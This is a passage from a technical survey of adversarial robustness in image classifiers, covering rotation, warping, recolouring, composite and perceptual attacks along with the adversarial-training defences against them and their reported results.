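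$$V=G*W,\qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } (i,j)$$

The attack then moves the pixels by V. Smoothing averages nearby displacements, so no pixel moves by more than ε in either direction. ε ranged from 0.25 to 16 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. PGD optimizes W, but this optimization is hard. Kang and colleagues used 30 steps per attack in training, compared with 10 for their other attacks, and 100 steps in testing. They were still not confident that PGD had fully solved the problem, so reported accuracy against warps may be too high.

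Early results suggested that L∞ training was fairly useful against warping. StAdv succeeded on about 99% of images against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but on 49% against a small L∞-trained network and 32% against a large one. The pixel attacks that Xiao and colleagues tried succeeded roughly half as often against the L∞-trained networks. The L∞-trained network that Laidlaw and colleagues tested did far worse against StAdv. Part of the difference is that Xiao's version of the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

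### Training on rotated images

Engstrom and colleagues compared several kinds of training. The "random" columns show accuracy under one random rotation and shift, and the "grid" columns show accuracy under the full search:

| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet unaltered | ImageNet random | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
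| L∞ attacks | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

L∞ training barely helps on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it lowers grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raises grid accuracy on MNIST to 95.8% and helps a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raises grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

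Worst-of-10 training is adversarial training with a crude search. It applies ten random transformations to each training image, runs the network on all ten versions, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

Voting adds further protection. The network classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and outputs the most common label. With worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of transformations, voting raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5%. The same combination reached 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's grid accuracy only to 7.9% and cut its clean accuracy to 80.4%.

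### Penalizing different outputs for the same image

Worst-of-10 training requires the correct label on the transformed image but does not compare the network's output there with its output on the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for any difference between the two:

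$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$$

Here x is the original image and x′ is a transformed copy from the worst-of-10 search. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 90.4%, with little extra computation. When training used a single random transformation per image, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 58.3% to 73.5%. This is higher than worst-of-10 training achieved without the penalty, and it took much less computation.

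Five-step gradient search also worked well in training, reaching 78.9% with a version of the penalty, even though gradient search is a weak attack on a trained network. Training apparently doesn't have to use the worst transformation each time. These gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml also proved that spatial robustness need not reduce clean accuracy when there is unlimited data. If the possible images fall into separate families of transformed copies, and the correct label does not depend on which copy of an image one sees, then a classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss. L∞ balls do not form such families because they overlap, so an image can lie within the allowed distance of two others that have different labels.

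The results partly fit this theory. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that naturally appear at various tilts, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points compared with ordinary training.

### What architecture can supply

The network's design can provide some of this protection. A layer is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. Convolutional layers are roughly equivariant to shifts, because they apply the same filter at every position. Group-equivariant layers extend this to quarter turns and reflections by applying each filter in several orientations.

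Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml compared a group-equivariant network with an ordinary one under the grid attack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No rotations in training | Random rotations in training | Random rotations and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 9.5 | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| Group-equivariant ResNet | 16.9 | 71.6 | – |

The equivariant design adds 7 points alone and 13 points when training includes rotations, but training on rotated images helps far more. Equivariance to quarter turns gives no guarantee for a turn of 17°. Even equivariance to shifts is only approximate in a full network, as the drop to 66.2% under shifts alone showed. The ordinary network with the penalty slightly outperformed the equivariant one, and the researchers left combining the penalty with the equivariant design to future work.

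*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. The table supports this mainly for networks that also train on rotated images. The same work notes that each new architecture is designed for only a particular set of transformations. A defender can apply worst-case training to any transformation that a program can generate, without redesigning the network.

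Spatially robust architectures also did not make up for training data that favours L∞ robustness. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) trained several such architectures on images processed to keep only the features that L∞-robust networks rely on. These networks resisted spatial attacks less well than those trained on ordinary images. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) studies whether combining ordinary layers with rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant ones can improve a network's adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

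### Training against L∞ changes as well

A network can learn to resist both rotations and L∞ changes, with some loss of performance. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on hiding the strong feature shows that these two goals can conflict, but they also trained networks on both, using the max method for each image. Rowe and colleagues did the same with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the original and the altered image. Both teams allowed rotations of up to 30°, shifts of up to 3 pixels, and L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ limit was 4/255 for Tramèr and Boneh and about 8/255 for Rowe and colleagues.

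| Experiment | L∞-only network, L∞ attacks | L∞-only network, union | Jointly trained network, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | 91.4 | 0.2 | 83.8 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | 71.0 | 8.7 | 65.7 |
| Rowe and colleagues, MNIST | 93.8 | 0.5 | 91.3 |
| Rowe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 53.0 | 10.6 | 49.9 |

Networks trained only on rotations score higher against rotations than the L∞ networks score against L∞ attacks, so a network that matched each of them on its own attack could reach the L∞ accuracies in the table against both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's networks fell short by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10, and those of Rowe and colleagues by 2.5 and 3.1. Rowe and colleagues used a coarser grid of 300 transformations, which may have inflated their accuracies, especially on MNIST. The coarser grid probably matters little on CIFAR-10, because almost all the failures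 there come from the L∞ attack. The jointly trained network had 50.7% accuracy against that attack alone.

The drop in accuracy from training against both attacks may arise partly because training misses a better solution, rather than entirely from an unavoidable conflict. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that on CIFAR-10 a rotated or shifted image usually has black areas at its edges. A program could check for them, send such images to the rotation-trained network and send all others to the L∞-trained one. This would match the two specialists' average accuracy of about 77%, while a single network trained on the average loss reached only 73.0%.

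A model that resists rotations and L∞ noise separately may also be vulnerable to the two combined. An attacker who adds L∞ noise to an already rotated image can do much more damage than one who must choose between rotation and noise.

### Random rotations at any angle

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied random rotations of up to 180°, with no attacker choosing the angle. They proved that robustness to these rotations conflicts with L∞ robustness in a variant of the earlier example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature, which is correct with probability p, now sits at the centre of the image, so rotation leaves it in place. The d weak features have means of 2/√d or −2/√d, in a fixed pattern of signs that reverses with the label. Rotation moves this pattern, so a classifier tuned to upright images can do worse on rotated ones.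 For a suitable p and pattern, the best classifier for upright images is at least 97% accurate on them and at most 85% accurate after a rotation.

An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by 4/√d, the limit in the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, can reverse the means of all the weak features. The researchers proved that any classifier then satisfies

$$\text{accuracy on rotated images}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{accuracy under L}_\infty\text{ attack}\big)$$

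If both accuracies are at least a, this gives a(1 − p) ≤ p(1 − a), and so a ≤ p. No classifier can exceed p on both, but one that uses only the strong feature reaches it on both. This limit is severe at p = 0.75, but at p = 0.95 the theorem allows 95% accuracy under both rotation and attack, so the size of the conflict depends on how reliable the best robust feature is.

Kamath and colleagues found a gradual trade-off in both ordinary and group-equivariant networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Training on wider rotations made the networks less robust to L∞ changes, and training with larger L∞ limits made their outputs less stable under rotation. The evidence for the loss of L∞ robustness is weaker, because the networks trained on rotations had no adversarial training and so had little L∞ robustness to lose. Before any rotation training, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had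 0.05% accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

Training for one kind of robustness after the other also fails, because the later stage erases what the network learned earlier. The researchers' alternative, CuSP, is a form of curriculum training, which starts with easy examples and makes them harder. It rotates each image at random, runs PGD on the result, and trains on that. Each time the learning rate falls, it raises both the largest rotation (120°, 150°, then 180°) and the L∞ limit (2/255, 4/255, then 8/255). On CIFAR-10:

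| Training | Unaltered | L∞ at 8/255 | Random rotation up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| PGD, then random rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| CuSP | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Random rotations, then CuSP | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

CuSP improves on plain PGD training with rotated images in all three columns. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from raising the L∞ limit in stages. When the limit stayed at 8/255, clean accuracy was only 58.1%. But even the best CuSP network loses about 8 points of L∞ accuracy and 13 points of clean accuracy compared with PGD alone. The losses were much smaller in the joint training of Rowe and colleagues, which covered only 30°. The networks and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from requiring the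 network to handle photographs at every angle.

### Certificates for geometric changes

A grid search leaves the angles between its points untested, so it can't prove that a network is robust over the whole range. Balunović and colleagues (2019) developed certificates that can prove this. The general approach is to divide the range of angles and shifts into small pieces, calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within a piece, and pass those ranges through the network, much as interval bound propagation does for L∞ changes. If the correct label is guaranteed the highest score in every piece, no transformation in the range can make the network misclassify that image. Splitting the range is practical with three parameters but not with the thousands in a warp.

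Fischer and colleagues (2020) and Li and colleagues (2021) instead built certificates on randomized smoothing, a more formal method related to the voting defence. The program classifies many randomly transformed copies of an image and takes a vote. Changing the input's angle slightly barely changes the mix of copies, so a large enough majority cannot flip within a range that the method calculates. The proof has to allow for interpolation error, because rotating a pixel image by 10° and then by 20° does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by 30°. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the program estimates the vote from a sample.

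## Colour changes, semantic changes and combined attacks

Recolouring a photograph leaves every edge in place but can change pixel values far more than the usual Lp limits allow. Researchers call changes to hue, brightness and similar properties semantic changes. Even large changes of this kind can look natural because all the pixels shift together. An attacker can also combine them with each other or with noise.

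### One colour map for every pixel

ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack in the earlier transfer tables, comes from Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. An Lp attack changes each pixel separately, whereas ReColorAdv picks a single function f from colours to colours and applies it to the whole image:

$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

Here xᵢ is the colour of pixel i. Pixels with the same colour still match afterwards, which preserves outlines and shading.

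The attack stores f as a grid of sample colours, each with a replacement, and interpolates for the colours in between. No sample colour may move by more than a fixed amount, and a penalty applies when similar colours move differently. PGD searches for the replacements that best fool the network. With ordinary red, green and blue values, the limit was about 25/255, three times the usual L∞ limit. The changes were less noticeable when Laidlaw and Feizi used CIELUV, a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see.

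They trained small CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks and also tested a wider network trained with TRADES on L∞ changes. L∞ changes went up to 8/255, and StAdv is the warping attack from the previous section:

| Trained against | Unaltered | Recolouring | L∞ | StAdv | Recolouring and L∞ | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
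| L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| All three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| L∞, with TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

L∞ training protected against recolouring slightly better than training on recolouring did, although Laidlaw and colleagues later found the reverse with larger networks. Training on all three attacks combined failed even against each attack on its own. One possible reason is that half of every training batch was unaltered, so if the attack was too strong to resist, the network could still lower its loss on the unaltered half.

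Converting every image to grey doesn't protect a network against recolouring, because the attack can still change how light or dark each colour is. A network that did this had 4.1% accuracy under the attack.

### Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast

Simpler colour attacks have only one number to choose. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, used four of them:

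- Hue adds an angle to every pixel's position on the colour wheel, up to half a turn either way.
- Saturation multiplies the strength of every colour by 0.7 to 1.3.
- Brightness adds between −0.2 and 0.2 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Contrast multiplies every pixel value by 0.7 to 1.3.

Worked examples for a CIFAR-10 image show how far these changes exceed the Lp limits:

| Change | L∞ size (limit 0.031) | L2 size (limit 0.5) | L1 size (limit 12) |
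|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, every value moved by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 307 |
| Brightness raised by 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 614 |
| Contrast factor 0.7, every value at 0.5 | 0.15 | 8.3 | 461 |
| Half a turn of hue, every pixel pure red | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

An L∞ ball large enough to include the brightness change would also let every pixel value change separately by up to 51/255, about twice the size that reliably misled people in earlier tests. The hue range is generous, though, because half a turn makes a red car cyan. People can still label such an image, but it does not always look natural.

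Each of these attacks does little damage by itself. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy was still 81.8% accurate under the worst hue change and at least 92% accurate under each of the other attacks. L∞ training increased vulnerability to these attacks. Brightness changes reduced an L∞-trained network's accuracy from 87.0% to 77.0%, a loss of 10 points, compared with 3 points for the ordinary network.

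This seems to contradict the ReColorAdv results, where L∞ training helped a great deal. The difference is probably due to ReColorAdv's much greater flexibility. Its CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 colours and so about 49,000 adjustable numbers, many more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. It can therefore make fine adjustments that resemble L∞ noise, while a brightness attack can only change all the pixels together.

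### Splitting the budget between two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a network that resists two attacks separately also resists a mixture of them. Their affine adversary picks a share β between 0 and 1, makes a change of the first type at β times its full limit, and adds a change of the second type at 1 − β times its full limit. With β = 0.5, for example, it could use half the L∞ limit and rotate the image by up to 15° instead of 30°.

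Against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two Lp attacks gains nothing. Suppose the first attack can lower the correct label's score by at most A, and the second by at most B. A linear score responds in proportion to the size of the change, and the effects add up, so the mixture can lower it by at most

$$\beta A+(1-\beta)B\;\le\;\max(A,B)$$

The attacker does just as well by using the whole perturbation budget on the better attack. The argument also applies to a network that is linear throughout both perturbation balls around an image.

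Mixing noise with rotation, however, can be strictly stronger than choosing between them, even against a linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the task with one strong feature and many weak ones, as long as the classifier gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. Intuitively, an attacker who halves the number of positions to which the strong feature can move frees half the budget for noise. The rotation usually loses little strength, because the best of half the positions is often nearly as damaging as the best of all of them.

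Nonlinear classifiers can also be vulnerable to mixtures of Lp changes. The nonlinear classifier from the earlier section adds a strong-feature term of 3 to a weak-feature sum of about 4, and it withstands an L1 change of 3 or an L∞ change of 1.5η when each is used alone. A mixed attack can combine two thirds of the L1 budget with one third of the L∞ budget. The L1 change of 2 reverses the strong feature, so its term becomes −3, and the L∞ change of 0.5η lowers the weak sum to about 2. The total is then about −1, which gives the wrong label.

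Tramèr and Boneh then tried mixed attacks on the networks they had trained with the max method:

| Dataset | Attacks | Accuracy, attacker picks one | Accuracy, attacker mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation with shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation with shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing in rotation lowered accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, while mixing L∞ with L1 lowered it by only 3. This fits the view that networks behave almost linearly close to an image.

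### Using both attacks at full strength

Rowe and colleagues argued that splitting the budget restricts the attacker unreasonably, because noise that people can't see on an upright photograph is also invisible on a tilted one. Their attacker rotates and shifts the image by the full amount, then adds noise up to the full L∞ limit. For a version of the same simplified task, they proved that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against this attacker if the strong feature can move to an eighth of all positions.

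They compared several kinds of training with TRADES:

| Trained on | MNIST, one attack | MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ changes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| The worse of L∞ and rotation | 91.3 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both applied together | 88.3 | 58.2 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| L∞, rotation or both, at random | 90.3 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

In the "one attack" columns, the attacker chooses either attack for each image. Training on the worse of the two gives the best results in these columns, but its CIFAR-10 accuracy drops from 49.9% to 14.3% when the attacker combines both. Choosing at random, for each training image, between the first attack, the second and the two combined more than doubles the 14.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. It even beats training only on the combined attack.

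These accuracies may be too high. The attack first finds the most damaging rotation without noise and then adds noise, so it can miss a rotation that is harmless alone but damaging with noise.

### Choosing the order of attacks

When an attacker applies several changes in sequence, the order matters. In Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet tests, changing the hue and then adding L∞ noise fooled an L∞-trained network on 72.3% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 64.6% in the opposite order. When the noise comes last, the attacker can adapt it to the final colours.

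Their composite attack combines L∞ noise with the four colour changes and rotations of up to 10°. Six attacks have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. The attack searches for a damaging order like this:

1. Apply the six changes in the current order. For each, take up to ten gradient steps on its size, staying within its allowed range, before moving on to the next.
2. Give each attack a weight for each position in the sequence. The weights form a table Z whose rows and columns each add up to 1.
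3. Build a blended image. At each position i, apply all six attacks to the previous result and average their outputs by weight:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j)$$

4. Shift the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the blended image, and rescale the rows and columns.
5. Turn the weights into a new order and repeat, for at most five rounds.

The blending lets the attack use gradients to improve the order. The full attack reduced the accuracy of an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with this search. Optimizing one change at a time also worked better than optimizing all of them together, probably because each search has fewer numbers to adjust.

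### What composite training gains

Hsiung and colleagues used the composite attack for adversarial training. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from networks that were already robust to L∞ changes. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50, where "five semantic" means the colour changes and rotation in sequence:

| Training | Unaltered | Hue | Brightness | L∞ | Five semantic | All six |
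|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| Composite, searched order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Composite training makes single colour changes nearly harmless and gives three times the accuracy of L∞ training against the five semantic changes. It lowers clean accuracy by about five points and L∞ accuracy by about seven. When all six attacks are combined, even the best of the trained networks misclassifies nearly four images in five, although the abstract describes the networks as robust to any combination of the attacks.

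On ImageNet, composite training raised accuracy against the five semantic changes from 9.0% to 38.9%, and against all six from 2.8% to 11.8%. Accuracy against L∞ attacks fell from 28.9% to 20.9%. Training took about three days on 64 GPUs.

Most of the benefit of training against semantic changes can be had without optimizing those changes. Hsiung and colleagues first applied random semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 training images, then used ordinary L∞ adversarial training on the altered images to further train a robust wide network. The resulting network's accuracy against the five semantic changes was 47.5%, compared with 8.1% for the starting network and 67.8% for one given composite training in random order.

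They also ranked ten leading models from RobustBench by accuracy under AutoAttack and under the composite attack. The AutoAttack and composite rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.36 to 0.38, which they took as evidence that Lp tests are incomplete. But the rankings from the random-order and searched-order versions of their own attack correlated even less, at 0.16, so this is weak evidence for that conclusion.

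Training on other semantic attacks can also reduce L∞ robustness. In *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time and measured its accuracy against 11 attacks, eight of them semantic. Fine-tuning on most of the semantic attacks lowered Lp robustness, while fine-tuning on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks.

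### Perturbation sets learned from data

No simple formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learned the perturbation set from pairs of images, each an original x and an altered version of it. They trained a generator g that takes the original and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and outputs an altered image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain size:

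$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder takes both images in a pair and outputs a code, and the generator learns to reconstruct the altered image from the original and that code. A penalty keeps the encoder's codes close to those that a third network predicts from the original alone. Once the generator is trained, the attacker runs PGD on the code instead of the pixels, and adversarial training proceeds as usual.

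Wong and Kolter proposed two tests of a learned set. The set should contain a close match for each real altered image, and randomly drawn codes should be likely to produce such images. They proved that a low enough training loss guarantees both. However, a generator could pass both tests and still have a few codes that produce bad images, such as ones with the object erased, and a worst-case search is well suited to finding those codes.

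On CIFAR-10 they learned a set from 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption. "Real" below means actual corruptions of those types, "new" means three types left out of training, and the last column is accuracy under attack at the largest code size tested:

| Training | Unaltered | Real | New | Attack within the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| L∞ attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 23.6 |
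| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

The generator clearly helps, but adversarial search beats random sampling only in the last column, where the same generator supplies the attack and the gain is 12 points. On real corruptions, random samples work just as well. A second experiment, on identifying materials in photographs under changing light, is less favourable to adversarial training. Against the generator's worst lighting, adversarial training reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. Under real changes of lighting, it reached 41.7%, compared with 45.2% for training on the real photographs.

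Pairs are often hard to collect, since few people photograph the same sign in sun and in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, needed only two separate collections, such as sunny signs and snowy signs. Their generator splits an image into its content and its conditions, then recombines the content with new conditions δ, so that varying δ gives anything from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. They trained classifiers on

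$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

where G is the generator, Δ the allowed range of conditions and w the classifier's weights. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ. To approximate the inner maximum, they either tried several random values of δ and kept the worst, or followed the gradient. Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over other methods on corrupted ImageNet images.

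Without paired images, the basic objective trains the generator only to produce images that, as a whole, resemble the snowy collection. It does not penalise changes to what a particular sign shows, so preserving the label depends on how well the generator separates content from conditions.

### Attacks with diffusion models

Recent semantic attacks often use diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the attacked classifier's gradient to shift the image slightly towards a wrong label at each step. Other methods convert a real photograph into the generator's internal representation and edit that. They can change shape, texture and colour together, whereas earlier semantic attacks usually changed only one. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes a conflict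 between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original image, and handles the two goals in separate stages.

Two 2026 papers continued work on such attacks. *IDATA* targets transfer, where an image made to fool one model also fools another. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* addresses attackers who cannot see inside the model.

Researchers call these attacks unrestricted because they set no Lp limit on the change. This makes them hard to use for measuring robustness, because a failed attack does not show that a defined set of images is safe, and a successful one counts only if people agree that the image still shows the original class.

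## Training on a learned measure of visual similarity

Another way to protect a classifier against many kinds of change is to define the perturbation set by what people can see. The ideal set, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the perceptual threat model, would contain every change that people fail to notice. A classifier that resisted the whole set would resist faint noise, slight warps and subtle colour shifts, even if its developers had never thought of them.

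Since nobody can specify that set, they approximated it by limiting a distance calculated by a neural network, and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. Even the ideal set leaves out some attacks, such as a bright sticker on a photograph, which anyone can see but which doesn't change what the photograph shows.

### Comparing images by a network's activations

The distance they used is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares a network's activations, the numbers that its layers output, for two images. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a grid of positions, with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. The calculation has four steps:

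1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplies five layers.
2. At every position, divide the channel values by their joint L2 size, so that they form a vector of length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long vector φ(x) and take the L2 distance between the two images' vectors.

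In symbols,

$$\phi(x)=\Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

where ĝ_l holds the normalized activations of layer l, and w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the channel values at one position are 3 and 4. Step 2 turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If an alteration swaps them, the squared difference at that position is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Dividing by the four positions gives 0.02, so if nothing else changes, the distance is √0.02, about 0.14. If the alteration instead doubled the values to 6 and 8, the distance would be zero, because step 2 removes their overall strength. With AlexNet's five layers, the distance between two images cannot exceed √10, about 3.2.

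The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because Zhang and colleagues had found that the distance works well without them.

### Attacks within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that keep the LPIPS distance within a limit ε. Both try to maximize a margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label.

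Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD. With an Lp limit, the best small step follows easily from the gradient. With LPIPS, it also depends on how the activations respond to each pixel value. A matrix J describes that response, so a small change δ alters the activations by about Jδ. The best step of LPIPS size η solves

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta,\qquad \delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|(J^+)^\top g\|_2}$$

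where g is the gradient of the loss and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The attack favours changes that raise the loss a lot but barely affect the activations. J is far too large to handle directly. According to Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, AlexNet's LPIPS vector has more than 500,000 entries, and J has a row for each. PPGD therefore approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of J with vectors. If the image has left the allowed set, a few rounds of Newton's method bring it back.

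The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01, optimizes the image, and multiplies λ by ten if the result is outside the limit. It does this up to five times, then projects the image back if it is still outside the limit.

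### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS limit in place of the Lp ball. LPA is too slow to run on every training image, so PAT uses a shorter version called Fast-LPA. Fast-LPA runs one optimization per image, raising λ from 1 to 10 during it, and skips the final projection. Some of its images therefore exceed the limit, so it is suitable for training but not for testing. When one network both classifies and measures distance, ten steps of Fast-LPA take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD.

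In self-bounded PAT, the network being trained also calculates the LPIPS distance, so the perturbation set changes as the network learns. In externally bounded PAT, a separate, pretrained network calculates the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet. They also used AlexNet to set the limits in nearly all their tests, because the same limit would mean something different for each tested network if that network measured it.

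### What people noticed

To check whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of ImageNet-100 images. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and the workers judged whether the two were the same. The researchers tested seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a similar rate would be expected even for an attack that nobody could see.

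The table shows how often they noticed each attack. The last column gives each attack's success rate at medium strength against a network trained on that kind of attack. For PPGD and LPA, this is a PAT network.

| Attack | Noticed, small | Noticed, medium | Noticed, large | Success, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
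| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 7% | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

PPGD is unusually strong for how little people notice it. LPA is stronger still, but workers noticed it in more than a quarter of pairs at medium strength, so the paper's description of it as "imperceptible" is too generous. The attacks are also only roughly equal in visibility at the medium strengths Laidlaw and colleagues used for their ImageNet-100 tests, because people noticed recolouring far more often than the other four attacks.

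The average LPIPS distance of an attack, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Each data point was an average for one attack at one strength, not an individual image. Any sensible measure would show some correlation, because making an attack stronger increases both its distance and its visibility. Moayeri and Feizi reused the data with SimCLR, a network trained without labels to match different versions of the same picture. They found a correlation of 0.854, which they described as comparable to those for LPIPS and plain L2 distance between pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found that LPIPS tracks visibility better than pixel L2, even when LPIPS is calculated with an untrained network.

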